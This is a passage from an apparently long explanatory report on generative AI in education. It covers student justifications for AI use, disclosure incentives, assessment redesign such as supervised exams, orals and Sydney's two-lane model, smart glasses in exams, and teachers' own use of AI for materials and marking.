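5. Students may then break even their own standard. Two who thought it was wrong to copy AI text had done so without realising it.

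A clearer syllabus helps with the second and third of these problems but not with the last two. Kim and colleagues counted 23 justifications that students gave for using AI, and sorted them into six groups:

| Justification | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody is harmed | AI isn't a person, so the student hasn't stolen anyone's work |
| AI's help was minor | The assignment was busywork, or a writing centre would have given similar help |
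| The student did the important part first | She had the ideas, wrote the prompts or chose the sources |
| The student worked on the text afterwards | She paraphrased it, checked it or made it sound like her |
| The student isn't responsible | Everyone does it, the instructor doesn't care, or nobody gets punished |
| The result is good | It saved time, got a better grade or taught her something |

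"Busywork" was the most common justification. Some of these justifications are reasonable in the right course. If an instructor cares only about a student's ideas, it matters a great deal that the student came up with them herself. Others would excuse almost anything. A student who believes that writing the prompt is the essential work can hand in any essay a chatbot produces and still consider it her own.

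Fifteen of the 20 students also switched justifications during the interview when one stopped working. One said that using AI against a teacher's wishes was lying and wrong, but that they would do it anyway. The student then argued that it was more ethical if they were trying to get something out of the assignment.

Kim and colleagues recruited only students who used AI for writing at least sometimes, so the study can't show how many students think this way. But it helps explain why some students who admit to breaking a rule on AI say they haven't cheated.

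### Why honest disclosure can cost more than silence

Some instructors allow AI as long as students say how they used it. Garcia Ramos, a chemistry instructor at Louisiana State University, made students fill in a form every time. The form, described in Garcia Ramos's *Development and introduction of a document disclosing AI-use*, asked for the assignment, the AI tool, the percentage of AI use, the exact prompts and the student's reasons. Students caught hiding their AI use got a zero for the task.

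In a general chemistry course with 238 students, 60 filed a form declaring their use of AI. The other 178 may not have used it, in which case they had nothing to declare. The declarations were surprisingly frank. Among the students who let Garcia Ramos study their forms, about 56 percent said AI did more than three quarters of the work. Most had pasted the questions in word for word, typically from worksheets. A teacher could learn from these forms that the worksheets were giving many students very little practice.

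But students may reasonably worry that disclosing AI use will count against them. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees had an instructor who allowed AI if students attached their prompts. The student had about 25 screenshots but submitted only the first few, expecting the instructor to disapprove of the full record. Another interviewee often didn't disclose AI use because it was "really hard" for teachers to prove. Several instructors interviewed for *Editrail* also said students weren't always open about AI use when the rules required it.

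Suppose an essay would get 80 marks, but the teacher takes off ten if the student declares that AI helped. If she says nothing, she gets 80, or zero if she is caught. Staying silent gives her a higher expected mark whenever the chance of being caught is below 12.5 percent. At Harvard, only about 7 percent of the seniors who admitted using AI against the rules said they had been caught. A student who cares only about marks would stay silent, and the deduction would fall on the students who told the truth.

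Teachers can't easily stop students from hiding their AI use by raising the penalty, because a harsher penalty doesn't make hidden use easier to detect. It would help more if teachers promised that declaring permitted use won't lower the mark, and showed students a long declaration that they consider fine. The promise is hard to keep when the teacher is marking the quality of prose that a chatbot wrote. In that case the teacher should probably ban AI for the writing instead of allowing it and then marking students down for admitting to it.

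### Whether a rule works without a check

Corbin and colleagues would say that most of these rules are only talk, because nobody can tell whether students follow them. Carrigan replies that stating expectations still changes what some students do. The UBC survey includes an experiment relevant to this disagreement.

Students saw pairs of imaginary take-home assignments and chose the one they would be more likely to use AI to help complete. The researchers varied what the instructor said about enforcement and about the purpose of the work, which let them estimate how much each statement affected students' choices:

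| What the instructor said | Compared with | Change in temptation to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| I will use AI detectors and meet flagged students | "I trust you to follow these rules" | −32 points |
| I can tell when students use AI, and reported five this term | "I trust you to follow these rules" | −21 points |
| I will meet a random 10 percent of students about their papers | "I trust you to follow these rules" | −16 points |
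| This will prepare you for exams | No reason given | −21 points |
| This will give you skills for future jobs | No reason given | −21 points |
| This has real-world connections | No reason given | −15 points |

This supports Corbin and colleagues in that every kind of check did better than an expression of trust. It also partly supports Carrigan, and probably Pope and Lee, because telling students what the work was for reduced temptation about as much as claiming to have reported five students.

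The experiment has serious limits. Students predicted their own behaviour on hypothetical assignments, and their choices between two assignments don't show how many would cheat on either. The enforcement comparison didn't include an instructor who said nothing, so it doesn't show whether "I trust you" works better than silence.

Some students break the rules. A list experiment at UBC estimated that 28 percent of students had knowingly broken a course's AI policy that term, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. At Michigan, 78 percent said they always or usually followed AI policies and only 6 percent said they rarely or never did, although those who "usually" complied may sometimes have broken them. Yet four in five thought their peers followed the policies only sometimes or less often. Publicising the 78 percent figure, as colleges once publicised how many students drank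 moderately, might improve compliance if McCabe and Treviño were right about the influence of classmates.

Wanting to comply isn't always enough. One student, whose teacher had banned AI completely, told Kim and colleagues, "I want to obey her, and I want to do what's right." The student kept using it and said the ban was only creating a moral conflict. This is a problem for Carrigan's reply, which depends on students who want to comply.

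A narrower rule might have worked better. In the UBC survey, 95 percent of students condemned having AI write a whole essay, but 90 percent saw little or nothing wrong with using it to polish grammar. A teacher who bans both can appeal to most students' consciences about whole essays, but the ban on polishing grammar goes against what most of them think is acceptable. If a course teaches grammar, the teacher will have to explain why the ban covers it, and may still need to watch students write.

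Precise rules also make it fairer to punish students who ignore them. Nevada State University's *Syllabus AI Statement Template* lists Grammarly and DeepL as AI tools alongside ChatGPT, and tells students to ask the instructor if they are unsure. A student who has read this could hardly claim they didn't know that a translation program like DeepL can count as AI.

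## Whether changing the assessment solves the problem

A school that can't tell whether students follow its rules on AI can set work that depends less on those rules. Teachers can watch students write, question them about what they wrote, or let them use AI and mark the result. Watching and questioning make it much easier to trust that a mark reflects the student's own work, but they take staff time and leave out some of what courses teach, particularly long research and revision. Allowing AI takes little extra staff time and removes the ban students might break, but the mark then shows little about what they can do alone.

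### Exams on paper and on locked laptops

In spring 2025, during Stanford's proctoring pilot, the economist Christopher Makler gave traditional supervised paper exams in one of his courses there. According to Stanford University's *Economic Analysis I*, he held two midterms in class and a final on paper, all closed-book, and allowed only a simple calculator. The midterms were partly practice to help students find out whether they needed to study differently. The final tested how well they had mastered the whole course.

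Much of Makler's exam policy deals with students who can't take the exam in person with the class. An official travelling with a sports team could give an athlete the test. A student whose summer job started too early could ask to take the final elsewhere at the same time as everyone else. That student needed an offer letter and approval in advance. These exceptions are reasonable, but somebody has to arrange and check each one.

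Supervision makes chatbots much harder to use, but it doesn't prevent all cheating. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, hears of about 5,000 malpractice cases a year. Almost half involve students who took phones or other communication devices into exams, according to Bauckham (2026), in *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026*. Some of those students probably just forgot to hand in their phones.

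Kumar wants universities to buy software that blocks the internet on students' laptops. Students could then type and edit their answers during an exam. Universities would also need spare laptops and someone to fix any that fail, and the software wouldn't stop a student from using a phone in their lap.

Neither kind of exam can show everything a good essay can. A history student may spend a month discovering that her first theory was wrong, then find better sources and rewrite the whole argument. A three-hour exam gives her no chance to do that, and may favour a classmate who remembers more and writes faster.

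### Writing in class

The philosopher Kate Manne moved all her students' writing into the classroom in autumn 2025. In *I Stopped Students Using AI This Semester*, Manne (2025) recalls telling them on the first day that many would use ChatGPT for take-home essays whatever her rule said, so they would write on paper with her and her teaching assistants in the room. She said this was "not because I don't trust them but because I think they are rational." They need high grades to compete for jobs, and teachers can hardly ever detect AI use.

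This is a kinder reason for supervision than suspicion. Manne also sets essays mainly to give students practice in arguing, and having them write in class helps ensure that they get that practice and that the mark reflects their own work.

The main drawback of having students write in class is the teaching time it takes. Schools have an advantage because their students are already in a classroom most of the day. A teacher could have a class plan an essay in one lesson, write it in the next and revise it in a third, keeping the papers between lessons. This tests more than a single exam does, since students get time to reconsider. But four such essays a year would take 12 lessons, or three weeks of teaching in a subject that meets four times a week. In a university course with only 12 seminars, even one such essay would take up a quarter of them.

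Students can still prepare at home with a chatbot and memorise some of what it gives them. Teachers can limit this by revealing the exact question only in class.

### Questioning students about their work

An oral exam can cover a whole course, or it can be a short interview about an essay or project the student has already handed in. The examiner can ask the student why she chose a particular example, then change the facts and ask whether her conclusion still holds. A student who has only memorised a chatbot's essay will usually find the second question harder than the first.

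An oral exam can also allow AI. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives the example of architecture, where professionals already use image generators to try out ideas. An examiner could play the client in a mock meeting while the student uses an image generator and explains the design.

Oral exams are a better test of speaking than of writing. Someone who can defend an argument aloud may still write badly, and quick, confident talkers have an advantage over people who need time to think. Examiners also can't mark anonymously, as they can with written exams. An AI voice examiner, which Ipeirotis wants to use at New York University, would save staff time, but someone would still have to make sure the student was answering without help.

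### Tasks that allow AI

A teacher can allow AI and mark what students do with it. She might ask them to have a chatbot write an essay on the causes of the First World War, then correct the essay's mistakes and explain the corrections. This can be good practice, since many of them will need to check AI's work in their jobs.

A student's corrections to a chatbot's work are poor evidence of what the student can do, because a chatbot can write those too. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues warn in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) that allowing any AI use in a task effectively allows AI to do all of it in most cases. Marking students' prompts doesn't fully solve this, since students can leave some out, as one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees did. Marks may also bunch together. If a free chatbot can produce an essay worth 65, the teacher either gives nearly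 everyone at least 65 or marks more harshly, which favours students who can pay for a better model.

Many teachers want something between a ban and full permission. For them, Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues published the AI Assessment Scale in 2024, and later revised it. The revised scale has five levels:

1. **No AI.** Students work without AI under controlled conditions.
2. **AI planning.** They may use it for early research, ideas and outlines.
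3. **AI collaboration.** They may also use it for drafting and feedback, but should evaluate and change what it produces.
4. **Full AI.** They may use it for any part of the task, while directing the work themselves.
5. **AI exploration.** They use it creatively, for example to attempt problems in a new way.

The scale helps a teacher decide what an assignment is for and explain it clearly to students. But when the assignment is homework at level 2 or 3, a student who is allowed to ask AI for an outline can ask for the essay in her next message, and her teacher won't know.

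Corbin and colleagues' argument against traffic lights also applies here. Materials for teachers from York University (2026) add that institutional demands can reward the appearance of change rather than real change. Putting a new label on an old essay question would be an example.

Sydney rejects scales and traffic lights for unsupervised work, arguing that unenforceable restrictions make marks less valid. It prefers a menu of AI uses from which students can choose freely, with teachers advising them which ones will help them learn.

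But teachers can design tasks so that a level's limits don't depend on students' obedience. For example, a teacher who wants students to use AI only for planning could let them bring an AI-assisted outline to class and have them write the essay there. This seems the best use of the scale's middle levels when marks matter.

Carrigan is fairly sympathetic to Corbin and colleagues' case for redesigning assessment, but thinks the redesign will take so long, with so little money available, that trust in qualifications could collapse before it is finished. He wants universities to keep telling students how they may use AI in the meantime. That is sensible, as long as nobody treats telling students the rules as a way of checking that they follow them.

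### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney divides assessments into two "lanes" according to whether it can vouch for the work. "Lane 1" covers secured assessments that students do in person, such as orals, in-class tasks and exams, and examiners decide whether to allow AI in them. "Lane 2" covers open assessments, in which students can use AI and teachers help them use it well. Under a policy Sydney planned to introduce by January 2025, teachers can no longer ban AI in Lane 2.

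The University of Sydney says that open tasks make up most of the assessment. Secured tasks cost more and take more work, according to slides by its staff, so the university wants to place them at meaningful points in a degree. One suggestion is an assessment at the end of each year that students must pass to continue, so that some courses could have only open work. The slides also list versions of the model at other institutions, including Curtin University and Auckland University of Technology.

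Sydney still trusts students to use open work for practice, but it doesn't rely on them to obey a ban. It expects a student who has a chatbot do everything to fail the secured assessments later. This works only if those assessments test the same skills. If a chatbot writes her long research essay and the secured part is a multiple-choice exam, she may pass without learning to do research. She may also find out too late that she lacks the skills, unless she has regular in-class tests like those in Park and colleagues' study.

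The weight of each lane also matters. Sydney's FAQ suggests that teachers will probably want open work to count for more, since students put more effort into it. But if open work counts for 60 percent of a course and a secured exam for 40, with a pass mark of 50, a student who gets 80 for open work done by a chatbot can score 10 in the exam and still pass with 52.

A rule that students must pass the secured part would stop this, but it wouldn't protect the higher grades. If the same student just passes the exam with 50, her total is 68. A classmate who did all the work herself and got 65 in both parts gets a lower total. Since the course allows AI in open work, the first student hasn't cheated.

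Some departments at Sydney have considered giving grades only for secured work and marking open work as pass or fail. That would solve the problem, but students might put less effort into work that earns no marks, which is the FAQ's reason for giving marks for open tasks. A department that wants its grades to show what students can do alone should probably accept that risk.

### Three routes in Australia

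Australian universities have to show that their graduates have learned what their degrees promise. The regulator TEQSA commissioned the guidance by Lodge and colleagues to help them do so, after all providers submitted action plans on AI in July 2024. The guidance doesn't tell universities which approach to take. It sets out three that they already use:

- **Securing the whole degree.** A university plans a limited number of secured assessments across the degree. This can reduce the total number, and suits professional degrees in which students follow a similar path. But teachers have to coordinate closely, and students may find it harder to choose courses or change degrees.
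- **Securing every course.** Each course includes at least one secured task that students must pass. Universities can introduce this quickly and teachers keep more control, but it depends on the security of dozens of separate tasks.
- **Combining the two.** Some groups of courses share secured assessments and others have their own. This suits large, flexible degrees, although students may find the variation confusing.

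Holding a few well-placed oral exams instead of one in every course can save a lot of examiner time. In a degree of 24 courses, a 15-minute oral in every course takes six hours of an examiner's time per student, while six orals take an hour and a half. For 200 students, that is 1,200 hours compared with 300.

Lodge and colleagues favour planning assessment across the whole degree where a university can manage it, but concede there are few successful examples in complex degrees. They also warn that securing the assessment in every course won't show that students have met the aims of a badly designed degree.

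The guidance supports the ideas behind the two-lane model and Corbin and colleagues' paper, but it isn't independent of either. Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu helped write both the guidance and the paper, and Liu also helped develop the two-lane model.

### An essay course with 200 students

In a hypothetical history course, 200 students each write two essays at home. Staff spend 30 minutes marking each essay, or 200 hours in total. The department keeps one essay as open work and replaces the other with two secured tasks.

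Students write the open essay at home with any AI they like, and teachers comment on it but don't grade it. Students also write a shorter essay on paper during an ordinary seminar, where a teacher is present anyway. Finally, each student discusses her open essay with an examiner for 15 minutes.

| New course | Staff time per student | Hours for 200 students |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the open essay | 15 minutes | 50 |
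| Marking the in-class essay | 15 minutes | 50 |
| Oral exam | 15 minutes | 50 |
| Changeover and notes after each oral | 5 minutes | 17 |
| Total | 50 minutes | 167 |

The new course takes 33 fewer hours than the old one, even though the orals take 50. Teachers save time by marking one fewer take-home essay and writing shorter comments on the other. If they still spent 30 minutes on the open essay, the total would rise to 217 hours. A second examiner in every oral would add about 67 hours more. The department therefore has time for orals only if it cuts other work.

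Scheduling the exams may be harder than finding the hours for them. At three students an hour for five hours a day, one examiner would need 14 days. Five examiners could finish in under three days, but they would have to agree on what counts as a good answer. Students who go first will also tell their friends what to expect.

Basing the questions on each student's essay limits that problem. If a student argues that Europe's alliances caused the First World War, the examiner can ask why she gave them more weight than Germany's decisions in July 1914, what evidence would change her mind, and how she found one of her sources.

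If only the two secured tasks count towards the grade, the department can vouch that a student understands her argument and can write a short essay unaided, but not that she did the research or could revise a long essay by herself. Sydney says that when an assignment's communication and critical thinking skills need to be verified, the format must be secure, such as an oral. But an oral alone wouldn't show whether a student can write, so this course also needs the in-class essay.

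### What the evidence shows so far

The case for redesign comes more from reasoning about what each task can show than from measured results. Lodge and colleagues report no results from universities that have followed any of their three routes. They ask universities to collect data and to check that students aren't routinely cheating on "supposedly secure" assessments.

The comparison of proctored and unsupervised ALEKS placement tests supports the narrower claim that supervision prevented most chatbot use, at least in mathematics and before late 2025. Park and colleagues found encouraging results from combining open homework with regular in-class tests, but their study had no comparison group without such tests.

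Perkins, Furze and colleagues also tried their scale at British University Vietnam and reported that misconduct cases involving AI fell. A university that permits more uses of AI will record fewer breaches even if students behave as before, so the fall doesn't show that students became more honest or learned more.

A fairer test would give some sections of a course the new assessments and others the old ones, then give all the students the same supervised task a few months later. Comparing the sections' results on that task would show whether students learned more with the new assessments. Researchers could also check whether marks from the new assessments predicted those results better than marks from the old ones, to find out whether the marks had become more trustworthy.

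### Coursework in England and the International Baccalaureate

Most marks in England already come from exams, because earlier governments removed much of the coursework from GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A levels, usually taken at 18. Ofqual is most worried about the remaining extended essays, which make up 20 percent of history and English A levels, according to Booth in *Scrapping essays over AI fears ‘never off the table’, says Ofqual boss*.

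Coursework worth only a fifth of the marks can still change a student's grade. If she would get 60 percent for her own work but gets 85 percent by using a chatbot, her overall mark rises by five points.

In March 2026, Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, asked exam boards to make students and teachers confirm more rigorously that coursework is authentic. He wrote that boards had detected relatively few AI cases, but that teachers worried about how much was going undetected. He also wanted boards to make full use of their penalties. In 2025, they took away a whole GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases and deducted marks in nearly 2,000 more, though these figures cover all kinds of malpractice. *Senior leadership team briefing pack* repeats the figures and advises schools to find out which qualifications they offer include coursework.

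Confirmation by a teacher can be unreliable, because the teacher may have seen only the finished essay and usually wants her students to do well. Bauckham told Booth that another option was to add "checkpoints" at which teachers review the work with students as it develops. He also suggested more footnotes and references. Checkpoints seem more useful, since chatbots can supply references too. But a teacher with 60 A-level students would need 15 hours to meet each of them three times for five minutes.

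Dyson (2026) reported in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that by July, Bauckham was promising "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications. He went further in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), published on 18 November, writing that it was increasingly difficult to establish whether unsupervised work, especially long writing, was entirely a student's own. He said Ofqual would soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and all three English A levels, and might change other subjects later. The letter didn't announce a final decision or say that exams would replace coursework.

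Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026), a consultation on new GCSEs from 2029, came out 12 days later. It proposes assessment entirely by exam in subjects including English literature, geography and computing, but entirely by coursework in art and design. GCSEs already relied heavily on exams, so these plans aren't all a reaction to AI. The exams wouldn't all be handwritten either, because computing students would have to show core practical skills on a screen. Bauckham told Booth that he worries less about art that students make with paint and pens in front of a teacher, although digital art is harder to judge.

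The International Baccalaureate, whose diploma is taught around the world, has kept more room for coursework. It announced in 2023 that it wouldn't ban ChatGPT, but that students had to credit AI-generated text as they would any other source. Diploma students also write an extended essay of up to 4,000 words. They meet a supervisor several times while working on it and finish with a short interview. These meetings resemble Bauckham's checkpoints and give the supervisor a reasonable chance of noticing that a student can't explain her essay. But the check still depends on the supervisor, who is from the student's own school, being willing to say so.

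### Who loses from secured assessment

Supervised exams are harder for some students for reasons unrelated to the subject. A dyslexic student may know the material but read the questions slowly. Other students may have hand pain that gets worse as they write, or anxiety so severe that they can't remember what they knew the day before. Take-home essays let these students work at their own pace and take breaks when they need them.

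*The off-ramp*, a Substack essay, calls the two-lane approach "disingenuous, misguided and unethical" and argues that it will roll back inclusive education. Its main point is that only secured tasks will count when a university has to defend its degrees, however much open work students do. Lodge and colleagues support secured assessment but share part of this worry. They warn that staff may fall back on timed exams because these are familiar, which could reduce the variety of assessment and worsen existing inequities.

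Universities can do a lot about this by offering extra time, a laptop or a quiet room, and by letting students try again after a bad day. The University of Sydney's FAQ recommends practice, multiple attempts and adjustments, and *The Sydney Assessment Framework* classifies assessments partly by how adjustments apply to them. A student who panics in large halls might do well in a practical demonstration or a conversation with a teacher she knows, though another student might find the conversation worse.

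These measures don't help everyone, because some students have no diagnosis or don't want to reveal one. But unsupervised essays aren't fair either if students who write their own compete with classmates who have a chatbot write theirs. The objection is strongest against a degree that depends on a few timed exams, and much weaker when a university offers several secured formats.

### Online degrees and AI agents

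Students who chose an online degree because they live far from a campus or care for a child can't easily come in for an exam. Their universities have usually relied on quizzes, discussion posts and essays instead.

Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* discusses browsers such as Comet, whose built-in AI agents can complete an assignment in Canvas, a widely used online course system, without the student taking part. A student who has a chatbot write an essay at least has to read the question and hand in the answer. If an agent does that too, a record of regular logins and completed tasks no longer shows that she took part in the course, and teachers lose some of the evidence they might otherwise use to support an honest student.

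Lodge and colleagues say universities must now rigorously examine whether any task done online or in a student's own time can show that the student has learned. They recommend particular care with degrees that depend entirely on such tasks. They also mention deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), which make it harder to treat oral exams by video as a simple solution.

An online university could ask students to take secured assessments at a local test centre, and planning these across the whole degree would limit the number of trips to a few. Some students still couldn't make the journey, so the university would have to arrange supervision near their homes or admit that it can't vouch for their work as confidently.

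### Glasses in the exam room

Students can also take AI devices into exam rooms. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reported in September that the University of Auckland in New Zealand had disciplined a student for taking AI glasses into a test. Organisers had explicitly warned students that smart devices were forbidden. The report doesn't establish whether the student got any answers from the glasses.

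Supervisors in South Korea also caught people wearing smart glasses twice in May 2026, during English tests that employers often use in hiring, according to KEYT. In Taiwan, staff found a pair on an applicant to a leading medical school during its entrance exam. *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* (Jha, 2026) reported that in June the University of Sydney began investigating allegations that miniature cameras had recorded exam content, which then appeared online. The allegations are awkward for the university because its two-lane model relies on secured assessments.

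Smart glasses can give a student a lot of help in an exam. In 2025, engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested a pair on an undergraduate exam. The answers earned 92.5 percent, which would have been among the top five scores in a class of more than 100.

Ulrich Speidel, who teaches computer science at Auckland, thinks the university has exam cheating under control for now, but that smart contact lenses would be "checkmate." Thomas Corbin, who led the paper on traffic lights, thinks universities are already past that point. He told Times Higher Education that when staff catch someone, it is mostly by luck, and that tighter exam security won't be worth the money or the scrutiny of students' bodies. He would rather universities used better assessments instead of exams.

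Corbin may be right that many cases go unnoticed, but a few reported incidents can't show how many. To cheat with smart glasses, a student has to buy them, bring them into the exam room and risk being caught by a supervisor, while a student at home just opens a chatbot. Exams can be more trustworthy than take-home essays even if cheating in them is possible. But they become less trustworthy as the devices get cheaper and harder to see, and this is a bigger problem for a university that bases a whole degree on written exams than for one that also questions students face to face.

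Ofqual expects exam boards to have staff trained to spot wearable devices by summer 2027, but Bauckham wrote that schools can't rely on invigilators alone. Banning smart glasses is easier than enforcing the ban, because invigilators will have to tell them apart from ordinary glasses, which some students need to read the questions.

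## Whether teachers use AI honestly

Most American teachers now use AI for their work, mainly to prepare lessons and materials. This is easy to defend even where students aren't allowed to use it, because students write essays to learn, while a worksheet only has to be good. It is much harder to defend a teacher who hides her use of AI or returns marks on essays she hasn't read. Few American teachers have received formal guidance on using AI for marking.

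### What teachers use AI for

Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,232 American public-school teachers by the polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education projects. Six in ten had used AI for work that school year, and 32 percent used it at least weekly.

Other surveys give different figures. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) cites a survey by the research organisation RAND in which nearly one in five teachers were using AI for teaching in autumn 2023. Education Week (2026) put the share using AI at 34 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 for *Hand in Hand* (Laird,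 Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). According to the news site MeriTalk SLG, 85 percent of them had used AI in the 2024–25 school year.

The estimates differ partly because surveys count different things as use. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports a survey of 11,500 educators by TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials. The 80 percent includes the 22 percent of respondents who had tried AI only once or twice. Without them, the figure is 58 percent, close to Gallup's. The rise in Education Week's own figures is better evidence of growth than any comparison between different surveys.

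Teachers mostly use AI to prepare lessons. In Gallup's survey, 37 percent used it at least monthly to prepare to teach, 33 percent to make worksheets or activities, and 28 percent to adapt materials to students' needs. Julia Kaufman of RAND told Education Week (2025) that teachers very often had AI rewrite a text for a different reading level. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) reports similar habits among British teachers, 54 percent of whom used AI for lesson planning and 50 percent for quizzes. But 39 percent also used it for school reports, which are closer to marking than to planning because they tell parents how their child is doing.

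Teachers in Gallup's survey who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, or about 220 hours over a school year. The total adds up their own guesses for each task, so it could be far off. Some said they spent the time on more detailed feedback, and some said they got home earlier.

### How much marking they hand over

Only 4 percent of the educators in TPT's survey named grading as a use of AI. The four uses that THE Journal lists add up to 85 percent, which suggests that respondents picked one main use. If so, many more may occasionally grade with AI.

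In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an analysis of about 74,000 conversations from that May and June. The conversations came from accounts with university email addresses, and Anthropic's software had selected them because they involved an educator's tasks. Developing courses and materials accounted for 57 percent, research for 13 percent, and assessing students for 7 percent, or about 5,200 conversations.

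Anthropic also sorted conversations by whether the educator worked through the task with Claude or had Claude do it. Educators mostly had Claude do the task in 48.9 percent of grading-related conversations, compared with less than a quarter of those about classroom teaching and materials. Anthropic, whose product was doing the grading, called this "concerning".

The 48.9 percent is a share of the conversations in which educators brought such tasks to Claude, not of all marking, most of which presumably involves no chatbot. The category also includes keeping student records. A conversation can't show whether the teacher had already read the essay, or what she did with Claude's answer. The filter picked up only about 1.5 percent of conversations from university addresses, so the analysis shows that some academics delegate marking but gives little idea how many.

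Anthropic also surveyed 22 staff at Northeastern University in Boston who had taken up AI early. They rated grading as the task AI was worst at. One had tried having a chatbot grade papers and found the results too poor to use. The same person added that students were paying for a professor's time.

### The Northeastern complaint

The best-known dispute over a teacher's use of AI also comes from Northeastern. Hill (2025) describes it in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it*. In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a final-year student, found an instruction in the middle of her organisational behaviour course notes asking ChatGPT to "expand on all areas" and be more detailed. She then checked the lecturer's slides and found garbled text, bad misspellings and images of office workers with extra body parts.

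The syllabus forbade students to use AI without authorisation. Stapleton objected that the lecturer was doing what he had told his students not to do. She complained formally to the business school and asked for a refund of her tuition fees for the course, more than $8,000. Her complaint also covered other aspects of the teaching. After several meetings, officials told her in May, the day after her graduation ceremony, that she wouldn't get the refund.

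The lecturer, Rick Arrowood, had taught for nearly two decades. He told Hill that he had uploaded his existing class files to ChatGPT, to the AI search engine Perplexity and to Gamma, which makes presentations, to give them "a fresh look." The results seemed great to him at a glance. He posted them online for students but didn't use them in class, where he preferred discussion. He noticed the faults only when officials asked him about them. He said that he wished he had looked more closely and that professors should tell students when and how they use AI.

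It isn't clear that Arrowood broke a rule. Northeastern's AI policy requires staff to attribute AI use and check the output. But Hill described the policy as recent, and The Huntington News, the student newspaper, dates its last revision to 31 March, after Stapleton found the notes. The university's refusal to give a refund doesn't show that it approved of the materials, because it could have thought Arrowood was careless and still seen no reason to refund a whole course.

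Most of the professors Hill contacted saw nothing wrong with making notes and slides this way. Paul Shovlin, who teaches English at Ohio University, compared it to using a publisher's lesson plans, as long as the professor edits the result. The editing matters, because Arrowood hadn't checked the slides carefully enough to notice the extra limbs.

### Other complaints

Hill also describes a case that seems more serious. A student at Southern New Hampshire University, whom Hill calls Marie, got an A for an anthropology essay in autumn 2024. Her professor had accidentally pasted a conversation with ChatGPT into the comments, including the marking criteria and a request for some "really nice feedback." Marie concluded that nobody had read her essay. The professor said she read students' work and used ChatGPT only as a guide, which the university allowed. When a second professor also appeared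 to use ChatGPT for feedback, Marie moved to another university.

In Britain, students on a coding course at the University of Staffordshire complained about being taught with AI. Slashdot's *'We Could've Asked ChatGPT'* quotes the Guardian's report that 41 students on a government-funded apprenticeship were taught for a term with AI-generated slides, which an AI voice sometimes read aloud. One of them, James, said students who handed in AI-generated work would be "kicked out of the uni." According to Gizchina's *Some UK universities are using "AI teachers" to deliver lessons*, a student representative had already complained and been told that teachers were free to use different tools. The course leader later promised that human lecturers would teach the final class.

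Another British student had less success. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an MBA student who told the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman, that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it. The ombudsman found it reasonable to trust the marker's account of their marking over an AI detector's result. That seems right, and students accused because of a detector score deserve the same treatment.

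### Four things that can go wrong

These complaints mix up several possible wrongs, and a teacher can commit one without the others.

Arrowood didn't tell students about the AI, and he gave them materials with mistakes. These were separate problems, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. The mistakes matter more for learning. Students can easily notice a picture of someone with three arms, but a beginner may miss a wrong definition in fluent prose.

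Marie's feedback may have been accurate as well as nice, but she was complaining about whether a person had read her work. If the professor did read the essay, her main fault was concealing her use of a chatbot. If she didn't, she gave Marie a chatbot's opinion under her own name.

A teacher who uploads a student's work without permission wrongs the student, even if the feedback is good. Students put private things in essays, such as an illness or their parents' divorce, and these remain after the name is removed. Aspen University's *Faculty Handbook* forbids staff to upload restricted student information. Asking for consent only partly solves the problem, because a student who needs a mark can't easily refuse. It helps more if the university chooses a system that keeps the work private and lets students opt for a human marker.

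### Why teachers may do what students may not

The argument for different rules starts from what each piece of work is for:

1. A student writes an essay to learn and to show what she can do. A chatbot's essay achieves neither.
2. A teacher makes a worksheet so that students can learn from it. If a chatbot's worksheet is just as good, students lose nothing.
3. A ban on AI in students' essays therefore gives no reason to ban it in teachers' worksheets.

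This is a good argument. In the gym comparison that Lin's commenters discussed, a trainer can move the weights on a trolley without missing the point of the exercise. Northeastern University's *Standards and Recommendations for the Use of Generative AI in Teaching* (2025), published seven weeks after Hill's article, similarly says that instructors have different responsibilities from students and don't always need to follow the same practices.

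But the argument depends on the worksheet being as good, so the teacher has to check it. The argument also gives her no reason to hide her use of AI. Shovlin compares using AI to using a publisher's lesson plan, but that normally has the publisher's name on it. Some professors told Hill that they didn't disclose their use of AI because students were sceptical of it. Students hide theirs for much the same reason. Teachers needn't label every quiz question, since a sentence in the syllabus would be enough. Northeastern suggests one saying that AI helped with some of the materials and that the instructor has reviewed and edited them.

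The argument is weakest for marking. A student who writes three pages for her professor expects the professor to read them, and she could have asked a chatbot for its opinion herself. Shovlin thinks the feedback is the main value that instructors add. A teacher who doesn't read a class's essays also lets down every student in it. The second step may extend to multiple-choice quizzes, though, because students may lose nothing there if a chatbot's marks are as accurate as a teacher's.

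Workload explains some of this, as it does for students. Marie noted that many of her instructors taught there as a "third job" and could have several hundred students each. If schools are to blame for setting busywork, universities are also to blame for giving lecturers more essays than they can read. A lecturer could still tell her students that a chatbot will comment on first drafts and that she will read the final version. Students would get quick feedback without being deceived.

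### Whether AI marks are reliable

Teachers disagree about how well AI marks. In Gallup's survey, 57 percent of teachers who used it for grading and feedback said it improved the quality of their grading and feedback, the lowest share for any task. The Northeastern staff were more negative. These are opinions. A proper test would compare AI's marks with the marks several people gave the same work independently.

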